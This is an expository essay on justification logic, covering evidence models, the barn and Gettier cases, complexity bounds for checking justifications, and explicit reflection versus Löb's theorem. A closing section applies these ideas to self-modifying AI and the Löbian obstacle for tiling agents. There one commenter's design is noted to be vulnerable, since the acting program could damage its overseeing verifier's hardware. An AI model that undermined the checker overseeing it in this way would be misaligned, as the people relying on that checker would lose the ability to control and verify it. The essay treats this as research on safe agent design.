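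### What makes t:B true

The derivation treats u and v only as names. Logicians mostly use models that Fitting introduced in 2005 to define how such terms affect the truth of a formula. A Fitting model has a set of possible worlds, a relation that specifies which worlds the agent considers possible from each world, and a list of the sentence letters that are true at each world. It also has an evidence function E, an idea from earlier work by Alexey Mkrtychev. For a term t and a formula X, E(t, X) is the set of worlds at which t is admissible evidence for X. The encyclopedia compares this to admissible evidence in court, which the jury should examine but which may be misleading.

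In these models t:X is true at a world Γ if and only if:

- X is true at every world that the agent considers possible from Γ, and
- Γ is in E(t, X).

The first condition is the usual definition of belief in epistemic logic, and the second ties the belief to a particular reason. The evidence function must itself satisfy three conditions, which make the axioms of J come out true:

- Application: if s is admissible for X→Y at a world, and t is admissible for X there, then s·t is admissible for Y there.
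- Sum: if s or t is admissible for X at a world, then s+t is too.
- Constants: if the constant specification contains c:X, then c is admissible for X at every world.

Positive introspection requires three conditions. Wherever t is admissible as evidence for X, !t must be admissible as evidence for t:X. Evidence that is admissible at one world must remain admissible at the worlds the agent considers possible from there, and the relation between worlds must be transitive. Factivity requires that the agent always consider the actual world possible.

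Four worlds are enough to model the barn example. In each, the driver considers only one world possible, because he assumes that every barn he sees is real.

| World | Object ahead | Fakes nearby? | World the driver thinks he is in | Is u admissible for B? | Is v admissible for B∧R? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (actual) | Real red barn | Yes | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Real red barn | No | 2 | Yes | Yes |
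| 3 | White fake | Yes | 4 | Yes | No |
| 4 | Real white barn | No | 4 | Yes | No |

The constant a is admissible for B∧R→B at every world, and nothing else is admissible unless the three conditions require it. By the application condition, a·v is admissible for B at worlds 1 and 2. B and R are both true at world 2, so u:B, v:(B∧R) and [a·v]:B are all true at world 1, as in the derivation.

An assertion can be false because the evidence is not admissible for the statement or because the driver does not believe the statement. The formula u:(B∧R) is false at world 1 for the first reason, since the driver believes B∧R but u is not admissible for it. For the second, let N be "there are fake barns nearby", and let x be an article about the fakes in a newspaper lying unread on the back seat. Even if x is admissible evidence for N, x:N is false at world 1, because N is false at world 2 and the driver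 does not believe it.

The driver instead believes, falsely, that there are no fakes nearby. This belief causes his trouble, and it is one of those for which the model contains no term, or recorded reason. The barn model therefore falls outside a stricter class that Fitting also defined, called fully explanatory models, in which every belief has a term.

At world 3, the driver is further down the road, facing a white fake. There u:B is true, since u is admissible and B is true at world 4, where he thinks he is. But B is false at world 3, so u:B→B fails at one of the four worlds, and relying on u there would have given him a false belief. Relying on v would not have, since v:(B∧R)→(B∧R) and [a·v]:B→B hold at all four.

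This result depends entirely on the list of worlds. If we add a fifth world in which the driver faces a red fake and v is admissible, v fails there just as u fails at world 3. Whoever builds the model has to know the colours of the fakes and decide how far away a fake can be and still count.

If t:B meant "the driver knows B for reason t", a Fitting model would have to make [a·v]:B true and u:B false while keeping u as a reason the driver has. It cannot do this. If v:(B∧R) is true, B is true at every world the driver considers possible, so u:B is also true wherever u is admissible for B. The first condition in the definition of truth does not depend on the term, so it is equally strict for every reason for B.

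### Reasons as sets of sentences

The models described earlier interpret each term as the set of formulas it justifies. Modular models give each possible world its own such interpretation, and t:F is true at a world exactly when F is in the set for t there, whether or not the agent believes F. In a modular version of the barn model, x:N can be true at world 1 even if the driver hasn't read the newspaper on the back seat, because the newspaper is still evidence of the fakes.

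Modular models may lack a property that *Epistemic Modeling with Justifications* calls "justification yields belief", and the paper classifies those that have it as Fitting models. Both classes validate the same theorems of J, so the choice between them does not affect what one can derive. The choice matters when an agent keeps a file that contains evidence for a statement the agent does not believe. A modular model can represent the file as it is, but in a Fitting model any assertion that the file contains evidence for that statement is false.

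In both kinds of model, evidence supports sentences, and evidence for one sentence may not support another that is true in exactly the same worlds. Logicians call contexts that distinguish between such sentences hyperintensional. M. J. Cresswell described the problem in 1975. A person may believe one of two logically equivalent sentences without believing the other, which is impossible if what the person believes is just a set of worlds. For instance, "the object is a barn" is logically equivalent to "the object is a red barn or a barn that is not red". In the barn model, u is admissible for the first sentence but not for the second, which mentions a colour that the driver may not have noticed.

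The simplest case is the difference between x:P and x:(P∧P), noted earlier. If the set for x contains only P, then x:P is true and x:(P∧P) is false. In the encyclopedia's mathematical example, 0=0 and Fermat's Last Theorem are both provable, so they are logically equivalent in the relevant sense, but nobody would accept a proof of 0=0 as a proof of the theorem.

An agent can still turn evidence for one sentence into evidence for an equivalent one if it has evidence for the equivalence. Suppose that s is evidence for X and e is evidence for X↔Y. If the constant c is evidence for the axiom (X↔Y)→(X→Y), then applying c to e, and the result to s, gives [(c·e)·s]:Y. In Fermat's case, e would have to contain a proof that 0=0 implies the theorem, which is as hard to find as a proof of the theorem itself.

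### Gettier's job applicant

In 1963 Edmund Gettier published two cases of justified true belief that did not seem to be knowledge. *Knowledge, Justification, and Reason-Based Belief* (Egré, Marty and Renne, 2014) summarizes both. In the first, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his pocket too. His conclusion is true and he has a justification for it, but he does not know it.

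Artemov formalized Gettier's reasoning in 2008, and the encyclopedia lists finding hidden assumptions and removing redundant ones among the uses of this formalization. Writing out the full derivation makes both easy to see. Let J be "Jones will get the job", C be "Jones has ten coins in his pocket" and D be Smith's conclusion. Smith cannot reach D from x:(J∧C) alone, because the employer might hire two people, and then nobody would be "the man who will get the job". He also needs evidence y, left unstated in Gettier's story, that the employer will hire exactly one person. If e is his evidence that this fact together with J∧C implies D, the result is [(e·y)·x]:D.

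The coins, on the other hand, are redundant. Let P be "Jones will get the job" and Q be "Smith will get the job". From x:P and a constant b for P→P∨Q, Smith gets [b·x]:(P∨Q). P is false and Q is true, so this is again a justified true belief that isn't knowledge. Gettier's second case has the same form, with a true Q that Smith picks at random. The term b·x shows the problem, since its only evidence about the job is x, which supports the false P and not the true Q. The derivation also needs a logic without factivity, because with factivity x:P would imply P.

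### Russell's prime minister

Bertrand Russell gave a similar example in 1912. A man believes that the late prime minister's name began with a B because he thinks that prime minister was Balfour. It was Sir Henry Campbell-Bannerman, so the belief is true, but the man does not know it. Strictly, the name begins with a C, as noted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Justification Logic*. Unlike Gettier's cases, this one also includes a good reason for the same belief, which the man could have had but did not use.

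Let B now be "the late prime minister's name began with a B", w the wrong reason for it and r the right one. The encyclopedia starts from three assumptions: w:B, r:B, and r:B→B, meaning that r is factive for B. The second and third assumptions imply B, and B implies w:B→B, since anything implies a true statement. So, oddly, the wrong reason is factive for B too.

The encyclopedia calls this "induced factivity" and shows it by removing r:B from the assumptions. In a model with one world, no accessible worlds and B false, let every term be admissible for every formula, except that r is not admissible for B. Then w:B is true, and r:B→B is true because r:B is false, but w:B→B is false. The factivity of w therefore depended on the assumption r:B.

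*Epistemic Modeling with Justifications* represents the situation by adding two sets of terms to a model, those the agent accepts and those that are knowledge-producing. The agent believes F if some accepted term justifies F, and knows F if some term in both sets justifies F. In Russell's example, the accepted terms are w, the constants, and everything built from these by application. The knowledge-producing terms are the same, but with r in place of w. Only terms built entirely from constants are in both sets, and these justify nothing beyond logic. So the man believes B, and B is true, but he does not know it.

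Russell's example is a better argument for justification terms than the barn. A correct definition of knowledge has to require that the reason someone believes B is also a knowledge-producing reason for B. A box cannot express this because it does not identify any reason. If the definition requires only that someone believes B and that there is a knowledge-producing reason for B, it wrongly counts Russell's man as knowing B, because w meets the first condition and r meets the second.

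But the model doesn't explain what is wrong with w. It assigns w and r the same set, which contains only B, and every term in the model is factive, including w, because B is true. The only difference between the two reasons is that the modeller put r, but not w, in the knowledge-producing set.

A more detailed record would make the man's mistake easier to find. His reason combines evidence m that Balfour was the late prime minister with evidence n that, if so, the name began with a B. If the record contains n·m instead of w, anyone with a list of prime ministers can see that m supports a false statement. The same check finds the error in Smith's reasoning in Gettier's example. It finds no error in the driver's reasoning, because both B and R are true of the object in front of him. A checker who confirmed every recorded statement about that object would find nothing wrong with u, since the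 problem lies in barns the record does not mention.

### Who decides that v gives knowledge

We judge from the story that v gives the driver knowledge and u does not. The encyclopedia makes this judgment at the "metalevel", outside the logic, so it is fair to ask whether the logic needs these terms. One could instead use two boxes, **K** for knowledge and **J** for justified belief. From **K**(B∧R) and **K**(B∧R→B) we get **K**B, and **J**B holds as well. The driver then knows that the object is a barn, and closure still holds, without any use of u or v.

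*Why do we need Justification Logic* argues that modal language does not fully represent closure, but *Epistemic Modeling with Justifications* grants that two boxes could reproduce the analysis of the barn and of Gettier's cases, because these examples are simple. The defenders' main answer, given in the encyclopedia's notes, is that with two boxes the driver's two beliefs differ only in their labels, "belief" and "knowledge", whereas the real difference is in the reasons. Someone tracking many reasons would need a box for each, plus rules connecting the boxes, and would end up rewriting justification logic in another notation.

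The point about many reasons seems right, and Russell's example supports it with only two. The complaint about labels is weaker, because justification logic needs a label too. If the driver saw the same real red barn in a second area, where all the fakes are red, all six lines of the derivation would be the same, but v would no longer give him knowledge. Nothing in the record would distinguish the two areas. The terms do make it possible to trace the label. If v is knowledge-producing, then so is a·v, and someone who doubts the conclusion knows to investigate v.

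The terms u and v may also stand for a single reason, since the driver may see the barn and its colour in one glance. If one term stands for that glance, it would have to be knowledge-producing as evidence for "red barn" but not as evidence for "barn". *Epistemic Modeling with Justifications* suggests pairing each piece of evidence with the one statement it is meant to support. The glance paired with B then serves as u, and the glance paired with B∧R as v. The derivation still works, but the driver's two reasons now differ only in the statement attached to them.

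Egré and colleagues use a logic that can express whether a reason is adequate. In their logic, a reason r is also a formula that means "r is an adequate reason". One axiom is that if r supports F and r is adequate, then F is true. Another is that an agent who believes r is adequate believes whatever r supports. A record of the barn could then include the claims that v is adequate, that u is not, and that the driver believes both are. Since "v is adequate" is a formula, there can also be a reason to believe it, such as a survey of the fakes in the area. Egré and colleagues argue that knowledge may be justified true belief after all, if the justification is adequate.

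They deliberately leave "adequate" undefined, and admit that the definition would be circular if the word meant "good enough for knowledge". They suggest that adequacy need not be circular, and their clearest example is a fully formalized proof, whose adequacy depends on its syntax. For perception, the question is open. *Epistemic Modeling with Justifications* lists among its unanswered questions whether an agent can check that a justification is knowledge-producing. The driver would have to find out about the other barns, since looking harder at the one in front of him would not be enough. If he learned about them from a survey, the survey would be recorded as another piece of basic evidence.

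## What it costs to check a justification

The derivations about the release and the barn were a few lines long, so a person could check them by hand. Longer arguments need a computer, and how much work it must do depends on how much of the reasoning the record contains. Logicians came to the question of how much work checking takes through logical omniscience, the assumption in ordinary epistemic logic that an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows.

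On this assumption, anyone who knows the rules of chess also knows whether White has a strategy that never loses, and anyone who knows the product of two large primes knows both primes. Artemov and Kuznets (2014), in *Logical omniscience as infeasibility*, explain why the assumption is hard to drop. A rational agent should at least be able to conclude G from F→G and F. But long proofs are made of steps this small, so an agent that always takes the next step ends up knowing every consequence. Some people know a strategy for tic-tac-toe that never loses, but nobody knows one for chess, because chess takes much more reasoning. □F does not measure how much reasoning it takes to know F.

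### Awareness functions and evidence functions

In the 1980s, Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern proposed a remedy that adds an awareness function to the possible-worlds model. The function lists the formulas the agent is aware of at each world. The agent knows F if F is true at every world it considers possible and F is on the list. A modeller can block any unwanted consequence by leaving it off the list.

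The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that no rule connects the entries on such a list. Let P be "the tests passed" and Q be "a reviewer approved", and suppose both are true at every world the engineer considers possible. If her list contains only P∧Q, she knows P∧Q but does not know P or Q separately.

One can fix this by requiring the list to include every part of each formula on it. But then an agent that is aware of F→G is also aware of G, so if it knows F→G and F, it must know G, and the K axiom holds again. Artemov and Kuznets find that such adjustments typically leave the agent either too close to omniscient or too irrational.

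The evidence function in a Fitting model also filters belief, but its application condition requires that evidence for an implication and evidence for its antecedent combine into evidence for its consequent. As in the barn example, evidence t for P∧Q and a constant c for P∧Q→P give evidence c·t for P. Q works the same way, so the engineer has a reason for each half of the conjunction, and each reason is longer than t. If the constant specification is empty, however, a model can have evidence for P∧Q and none for P, as in the awareness example.

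### Measuring the proof against the claim

Because terms grow with the reasoning, Artemov and Kuznets could turn omniscience into a question about size. They call a proof feasible if its size is at most polynomial in the size of the claim, which means that some fixed power, such as n² or n³, limits its growth. They propose two tests for a system:

- Weak test: whenever the system proves a claim that the agent knows F, F has a proof of size polynomial in the size of that claim.
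- Strong test: a program can construct a proof of F from the claim in polynomial time.

The work of checking is measured against the size of the whole knowledge claim, including the justification, because stating Fermat's Last Theorem helped nobody to prove it. By contrast, the term that the proof assistant Coq produced for the Four Colour Theorem contains enough information for a computer to reconstruct and verify the proof.

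Ordinary epistemic logics almost certainly fail both tests. The claim □F is only one symbol longer than F, so if a logic passed the weak test, every theorem would have a proof whose size is polynomial in the size of the theorem. The theorems include all the tautologies of propositional logic. A single row of a truth table can show that a formula is not a tautology, but nobody knows a kind of proof that is short for every tautology. NP is the class of questions where every "yes" has a short proof that is easy to check, and coNP is the class where every "no" has one. If a modal logic passed the weak test, the two classes would be equal, which most experts think is false. If it passed the strong test, every problem in NP would have a polynomial-time solution, which is even less likely.

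H. N. Duc tried to avoid omniscience with logics in which an agent that knows F→G and F may come to know G after some effort. Artemov and Kuznets show that his formula for knowledge after effort has the same problem, because it is only a few symbols longer than F and leaves out the amount of effort. They then add information to the box in stages. The table applies each stage to P→P, whose derivation used three axioms and two applications of modus ponens.

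| System | Claim that the agent knows P→P | What a checker still has to find |
|---|---|---|
| S4 | □(P→P) | The whole proof |
| S4step | □₅(P→P) | The arrangement of the steps and the axioms |
| S4• | [(•·•)·•] (P→P) | The axioms |
| LP without sums, at most one axiom scheme per constant | [(b·a)·c]:(P→P) | Nothing that requires guessing |

S4step counts the steps in a proof, and it passes the weak test if we measure a proof's size by the number of formulas in it, regardless of their length. S4• also records how the steps fit together, and it passes the weak test if we measure size by the length of the written proof. The version of LP in the last row passes the strong test, because a program can write down the general form of each axiom that the constants name, then work through the term and find the most general formulas that make each step fit.

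Both restrictions on LP matter. An axiom scheme is a pattern such as P→(Q→P), where any formulas may replace P and Q. A constant specification is injective if each constant justifies at most one scheme. Under the total specification every constant justifies every axiom, so (b·a)·c contains no more information than (•·•)·•. Sums create a similar problem, because a checker must work out which part of each sum the proof needs. A term with ten two-part sums can leave 1,024 combinations to try.

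The constants also make a short term depend on a separate list, the constant specification, which records the axioms each constant justifies. Artemov and Kuznets (2009), in *Logical Omniscience as a Computational Complexity Problem*, note that an infinite constant specification can contain an infinite amount of information. They therefore consider longer claims of the form "if these constants justify these axioms, then t:F", which include the relevant part of the specification.

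The tests apply to theorems, but the release decision depends on two hypotheses, the team's rule and the test log. Artemov and Kuznets leave reasoning from assumptions to future work, so their result doesn't directly cover the engineer's record, though other complexity results do.

### Checking a derivation, checking a term, finding a term

Suppose first that the engineer hands over her whole derivation of [r·x]:R. A program checks that each line is an axiom, a listed hypothesis, a member of the constant specification, or the result of modus ponens. This takes time polynomial in the length of the derivation if the program can also decide in polynomial time what belongs to the specification. Buss and Kuznets (2011) make that assumption for all their results in *Lower Complexity Bounds in Justification Logic*.

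If she gives the program only the assertion t:F, it must find a derivation that matches the term. Nikolai Krupski proved in 2006 that deciding whether LP derives t:F is in NP, and *Complexity Issues in Justification Logic* (Kuznets, 2008) extended the bound to other justification logics. The bound assumes that the constant specification is schematic, meaning that each constant justifies zero or more whole axiom schemes and nothing else.

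The proof uses a small set of rules called the \*-calculus, which derives justification assertions from other justification assertions. Each rule makes the term longer, so a program can work backwards from t through its parts. For [r·x]:R, the last step must have been an application, so there must be a formula G where r justifies G→R and x justifies G. The hypotheses r:(P→R) and x:P meet this requirement when G is P. Achilleos (2015) states in *NexP-completeness and Universal Hardness Results for Justification Logic* that deciding whether these rules lead from a finite list of justification assertions to t:F is also in NP.

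Buss and Kuznets showed that deciding t:F can be as hard as any problem in NP if the specification is axiomatically appropriate and injective. They took a standard hard problem, whether a given number of points in a network can touch every link, and translated it into justification terms. These terms can use a sum of two constants, one for P∧Q→P and one for P∧Q→Q. A reader can't tell from such a term which half of a conjunction the proof used, and working that out amounts to solving the network problem.

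The remaining task is to find a term when the engineer supplies only F. With an axiomatically appropriate specification, F has a term exactly when the logic proves F. In 2000 Kuznets gave an algorithm that places the question of whether the logic proves F in the class Π₂ᵖ, for J, JT, J4 and LP with a schematic specification. Milnikel (2005), in *Derivability in the Logic of Proofs is Πp2-complete*, proved that this question for LP is as hard as any in that class, assuming an axiomatically appropriate and injective specification. Achilleos later removed the need for injectivity, so the result covers LP with the total specification.

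A problem in Π₂ᵖ amounts to deciding whether every short object of one kind has a matching short object of a second kind. Here the first object is an attempt to make F false, and the second is a derivation showing that the attempt fails. The corresponding modal logics are complete for PSPACE, the class of problems a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. That class contains Π₂ᵖ and is probably larger, so writing reasons into the formulas seems to make theorems easier to recognize.

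Internalization builds a term for F line by line from a derivation of F, but knowing only that a term exists does not provide one. Without a derivation, there may be no short term to find. If every theorem had a term of polynomial size, the term and its \*-derivation would give a short proof of any tautology, and NP would equal coNP. Buss and Kuznets note in *NP-completeness of rLP* that translating proofs from S4 to LP may produce terms exponentially large in the size of the formula.

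### Why one world is enough

Before logicians could measure how much computation a check takes, they had to show that a program can do it. Alexey Mkrtychev proved in 1997 that a program can decide whether LP proves a given formula, using models with only one world. Each model consists of a truth value for each sentence letter and an evidence function. Every formula that LP does not prove is false in some such model.

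In modal logic, making □F false requires another world where F is false, and the boxes inside F may require more worlds. In justification logic, t:F can be false just because t is not admissible evidence for F. A program searching for a model that makes a formula false therefore needs to consider only the sentence letters and justification assertions in that formula.

Suppose the engineer reverses the order of her term and claims that r:(P→R)→(x:P→[x·r]:R) is a theorem. Kuznets's algorithm would test this as follows:

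1. Mark r:(P→R) and x:P as true and [x·r]:R as false, which is the only way to make the formula false.
2. In a logic with factivity, also mark P→R and P as true. This is consistent if R is true.
3. Use the \*-calculus to check whether the assertions marked true lead to the one marked false. They do not, because x would have to justify an implication ending in R, and the only formula it justifies is P.

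The reversed claim, which uses x·r, has a countermodel, so it is not a theorem. If we replace x·r with r·x, a single application step derives the assertion that a countermodel must make false, so no countermodel exists and the formula is a theorem.

*Justification logic enjoys the strong finite model property* (2015) also shows that many justification logics are decidable, using models with any finite number of worlds. Kuznets's 2008 thesis, however, includes an undecidable one.

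The computation required rises when several agents use each other's evidence. One agent may accept whatever another agent's evidence supports, or be able to verify that the other agent has that evidence. *Complexity Jumps In Multiagent Justification Logic Under Interacting Justifications* (2014) shows that deciding what is a theorem can then become PSPACE-complete. Achilleos describes a four-agent logic in which testing whether a formula can be true is complete for NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions may take exponential time even to check. But if the specification is schematic, deciding a particular assertion t:F remains in NP throughout this family of logics, which is a good reason for agents to exchange terms instead of bare conclusions.

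### When a derivation uses a lemma twice

All these bounds are relative to the size of the input, and terms can become very large. A justification term has to repeat a lemma's whole term at each use, whereas a derivation can prove the lemma once and refer back to it.

Suppose that the team approves each version of its program by comparing it with the previous one. Let Rₙ be "the team may release version n" and let tₙ be the evidence for it. A security review s shows that version n is secure if version n−1 was fit for release, and a performance test p shows that version n is fast enough on the same condition. A rule q permits release if both results hold. Then:

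tₙ = (q·(s·tₙ₋₁))·(p·tₙ₋₁)

Each version has its own s, p and q. Each new term contains the previous one twice, plus three new variables and four applications, so its size is twice the previous size plus seven. If the evidence for version 0 is a single variable, the size of tₙ is 8·2ⁿ−7. The derivation needs one line for version 0 and seven for each later version, counting an application as one line.

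| Version | Lines in the derivation | Symbols in the term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 71 | 8,185 |
| 20 | 141 | 8,388,601 |

Passing Artemov and Kuznets's tests does not prevent this growth, because they compare the proof with the claim. The claim t₂₀:R₂₀ is very long, so a short proof of R₂₀ passes easily. For a long record, it makes more sense to store each distinct part of a term once and refer to it by name. The evidence for version 20 then has 141 entries, and a program can check each entry once.

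The team could also shorten the record by starting a new one at version 10, with a new variable y and the hypothesis y:R₁₀. The term for version 20 would then have 8,185 symbols even when written out in full. But y would be basic evidence in the new record, so a checker could confirm only that the approval of version 20 follows from the approval of version 10 and the later reviews. To check version 10 itself, the checker would need the old record.

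## A verifier that extends itself

Another way to keep proofs short is to add new rules of inference to the checker, so that one step replaces many. But a faulty rule could make the checker accept a false statement. In 1979 Martin Davis and Jacob Schwartz proposed that a verification system should be sound, extensible and stable. Sound means that the proofs it certifies are correct, extensible means that users can add rules the system has verified, and stable means that these rules never let it prove anything it could not prove before.

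In *On Explicit Reflection in Theorem Proving and Formal Verification*, Artemov (1999) asked what users have to trust to get all three properties. He assumed that a verified fact deserves no more confidence than the system that verified it, and he counted any assumption users make about the system among the things they have to trust.

### When a new rule is safe

Let V be a verification system such as Peano arithmetic (PA). In this section, t:F means that t codes a proof of F in V, and □F means that such a proof exists. The simplest way to verify a new rule "from F, infer G" is to prove F→G in V. V can then prove that the rule adds no theorems. Nuprl, a proof assistant developed at Cornell University, supported extensions of this kind.

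Some safe rules fail this test, such as "from F, infer □F". Anyone who has proved F can also prove that a proof of F exists, but V does not prove F→□F for every F, since a statement may be true but have no proof in V. A weaker test is to prove □F→□G, which means that if F has a proof, so does G. Artemov calls V stable if adding a rule that passes this weaker test never produces a new theorem.

He showed that V is stable if and only if it proves F whenever it proves □F. To see why stability requires this, suppose that V proves □F. Then the rule "from 0=0, infer F" passes the weaker test, because V proves □(0=0)→□F. This rule allows F to be derived in one step, so it adds a theorem unless V could already prove F. The step from □F to F is called implicit reflection, because □F means only that a proof of F exists, without giving one.

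Even a consistent system can fail the condition. Let T be PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent". If PA is consistent, this axiom is false, but PA cannot refute it, so T is also consistent. T proves that some number codes a proof of 0=1, but does not prove 0=1. PA meets the condition if its theorems are true, as nearly everyone believes, but it cannot prove that it meets the condition.

### Löb's theorem and the tower of theories

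In 1955 Martin Löb proved that a system like V can prove □F→F only if it can prove F. The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem:

1. Suppose V proves □F→F. Then V with the extra axiom ¬F proves ¬□F, which means that V does not prove F.
2. If V does not prove F, then adding ¬F to V causes no contradiction. So V with ¬F proves its own consistency.
3. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system of this kind can do that. So V with ¬F is inconsistent, which means that V proves F.

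V is stable if □□F→□F holds for every F. If V could prove its own stability, it could prove the case where F is the contradiction ⊥, which is □□⊥→□⊥. By Löb's theorem, applied to □⊥, V would then prove □⊥, which states that V is inconsistent.

A stronger theory can prove that V is stable. One such theory, V₁, adds every formula □F→F to V as an axiom. But proofs in V₁ can use the new axioms, so proving that V₁ is stable takes a still stronger theory, V₂, and so on. Artemov calls the result a "reflection tower". Using a result of Solomon Feferman, he showed that a theory strong enough for the whole tower contains every true statement of the form "for all n, P(n)", where a program can check P(n) for each n. These statements include the consistency of standard set theory, if that theory is consistent. No program can list all the theorems of a theory this strong.

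### Reflection with a proof in hand

The tower arises because □F does not say which proof it refers to. For a specific number t, as explained earlier, PA can prove t:F→F. Artemov calls this explicit reflection. His report also shows that V can verify the corresponding rule, "from t:F, infer F". Given t and F, an algorithm finds a proof p of t:F→F. If y is a proof of t:F, then p·y is a proof of F, and V can prove this for every y:

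y:(t:F) → [p·y]:F

To add any new rule "from F, infer G", he recommends that the designer verify it by supplying a computable function f and proving in V that, for every y, if y is a proof of F then f(y) is a proof of G. For the rule "from F, infer □F", f(y) consists of the calculation confirming that y is a proof of F, followed by the conclusion that a proof exists.

V can prove that a rule verified in this way adds no theorems. Any proof in the extended system can be translated into a proof of the same statement in the original system. The translation goes from the axioms to the conclusion, keeping the axioms and the steps that use old rules, and replacing each use of the new rule with the steps that f produces. Since V itself proves that this always works, V₁ and the rest of the tower are not needed.

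Users still have to trust that V is consistent. If V proves t:F, consistency alone guarantees that t is a proof of F. If t were not a proof of F, V could also prove ¬(t:F) by calculation and would be inconsistent. Explicit reflection therefore lets V extend itself without requiring more trust, but it gives no new reason to trust V.

### Why Löb's principle has no explicit version

The logic GL, which describes provability in PA, includes Löb's theorem as the axiom □(□F→F)→□F. If terms could replace all its boxes, explicit reflection would run into the same trouble as implicit reflection. Nogina (2014), in *On Logic of Formal Provability and Explicit Proofs*, showed that they cannot. She works in GLA, a logic that has both boxes and the terms of LP. Suppose that some terms u and v make the explicit version a theorem when F is ⊥:

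1. x:(u:⊥→⊥) → v:⊥ (the supposed theorem)
2. v:⊥ → ⊥ (factivity)
3. ¬x:(u:⊥→⊥) (from 1 and 2)
4. ¬c:(u′:⊥→⊥) (from 3, with the constant c in place of x, which turns u into u′)
5. c:(u′:⊥→⊥) (constant specification, since u′:⊥→⊥ is a factivity axiom)

Lines 4 and 5 contradict each other, so there are no such terms. Line 5 is harmless in LP, where it means that c proves that u′ is not a proof of a contradiction. Replacing the terms with boxes would turn it into □(□⊥→⊥), which means that V proves its own consistency.

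GLA has a version of Löb's principle that keeps one box. If x is a proof of □F→F, then a term built from x is a proof of F. Evan Goris proved that terms can replace all the boxes in a theorem of GL only if it is also a theorem of S4.

The argument depends on factivity. *A Note on Fixed Points in Justification Logics* describes a logic called EGL, which adds an explicit Löb axiom to J4 and corresponds to GL. J4 has no factivity axiom, so lines 2 and 5 are not available there. But a verifier needs factivity to get from t:F to F.

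### Can an agent trust its successor?

The same problem arises for self-modifying AI. *AI reflection problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes up a question from Eliezer Yudkowsky's talk at the 2011 Singularity Summit about how an AI could prove things about its own proofs and rewrite itself on that basis. Suppose agent A is considering replacing itself with agent B, which will take an action whenever it proves that the action is good. A first wants to prove that whatever B proves is true. If B uses the same formal system as A, this means proving □F→F for every F, which Löb's theorem rules out.

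In the comments, the post's author distinguished "there exists a proof of P" from "we have proved P", and cited Artemov's report in support of using explicit proofs. Another commenter agreed that t:P→P is provable for any given t and P, but objected that A has to decide before B has found its proofs, so A would need to prove the principle for every possible t at once. Löb's theorem rules this out too.

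The objection depends on where "for all t" is placed relative to "V proves". *Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025) gives a result by Feferman that lies between the two positions in the debate, shown in the middle row of the table.

| Claim | What it means when F is 0=1 | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| For each t, V proves t:F→F | V has a separate proof for each number that it does not code a proof of 0=1 | Yes |
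| V proves "for all t, □(t:F→F)" | V has one proof that all these separate proofs exist | Yes |
| V proves "for all t, t:F→F" | V has one proof that no number codes a proof of 0=1 | Only if V proves F |

The claim in the last row fails because t does not occur in F, so "for all t, if t is a proof of F, then F" is equivalent to "if there is a proof of F, then F", which is □F→F. V also cannot derive the claim from the middle row. To remove the box from □(t:F→F) for every t, V would need implicit reflection, which is the principle in question.

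Artemov's translation comes closer to what A wants. If B's system extends A's by explicitly verified rules, A can prove that every proof B might find translates into a proof in A's system. The post's author sketched a similar idea but doubted that it would help much, since the translation is trivial when the two systems are equivalent. The translation shows that B's proofs are as good as A's. To conclude that B's actions will be good, A would also have to know that whatever it proves is true.

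This is why explicit reflection solves the designer's problem but not the agent's. The designer already trusts V and wants to know that a new rule requires no further trust, but the agent needs a proof that V is trustworthy, or at least that V's conclusions about actions will be true.

Explicit reflection would be enough if A did not have to approve B's conclusions in advance. B could submit each proof to A's checker before acting, and the checker would then have a specific t. One commenter proposed a related design, in which a program M, which never modifies itself, searches for a proof that a new acting program would do better than the current one, and replaces the current one when it finds such a proof. But the acting program operates in the same world as M, as the commenter admitted, and could damage M's hardware.

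### Tiling agents

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied the problem formally in a paper on "tiling agents" for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety. A property of an agent tiles if the agent's successors keep it, and so do their successors. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains that, for agents that reason by logical proof, trusting a successor means being able to prove that its conclusions will be true. The failure of such proofs is called the Löbian obstacle.

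In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky (2013) says the reason for wanting proofs is to keep each self-modification from adding a significant independent risk of disaster. If each of 100 modifications carried an independent 1% risk, the total risk would be about 63%.

An agent can get around the obstacle for a while by starting high in the tower. An agent that reasons in V₁ can prove that the conclusions of a successor using V are true, because V₁ has □F→F as an axiom for every F. But that successor cannot approve another agent that uses V. From V₁₀, this method allows ten modifications, each to a weaker theory. Artemov's designer would instead have to move to a stronger theory to justify each new extension.

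Later work has looked at agents that do not need proofs. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Armstrong did not show that the properties of such agents tile, but the paper sketches basic results of this kind for agents that maximize expected utility.

### Selector proofs

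Artemov has since argued that a system like PA can prove its own consistency after all. His argument uses selector proofs, which he set out in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024). A selector proof of "F(n) for every number n" consists of a program s, which produces a proof of F(n) for each n, and a single proof v that s always succeeds:

v:∀x[s(x):F(x)]

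This form comes from replacing boxes with terms, as in the realization theorem. Gödel's translation turns "for all x, F(x)" into □∀x□F(x). The term v replaces the outer box and s(x) replaces the inner one.

For the consistency of PA, F(x) is "x does not code a proof of 0=1". Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, describes how s works when it receives a derivation d:

1. It finds a number n that limits the complexity of the formulas in d.
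2. It constructs a definition of truth for formulas up to that complexity. PA can define truth for each level of complexity, but not for all levels at once.
3. It proves, line by line, that every formula in d is true according to this definition.
4. Since 0=1 is not true according to the definition, d is not a proof of 0=1.

PA proves that this procedure works for every x. Selector proofs add no theorems to PA, because explicit reflection turns s(n):F(n) into an ordinary proof of F(n) for each specific n.

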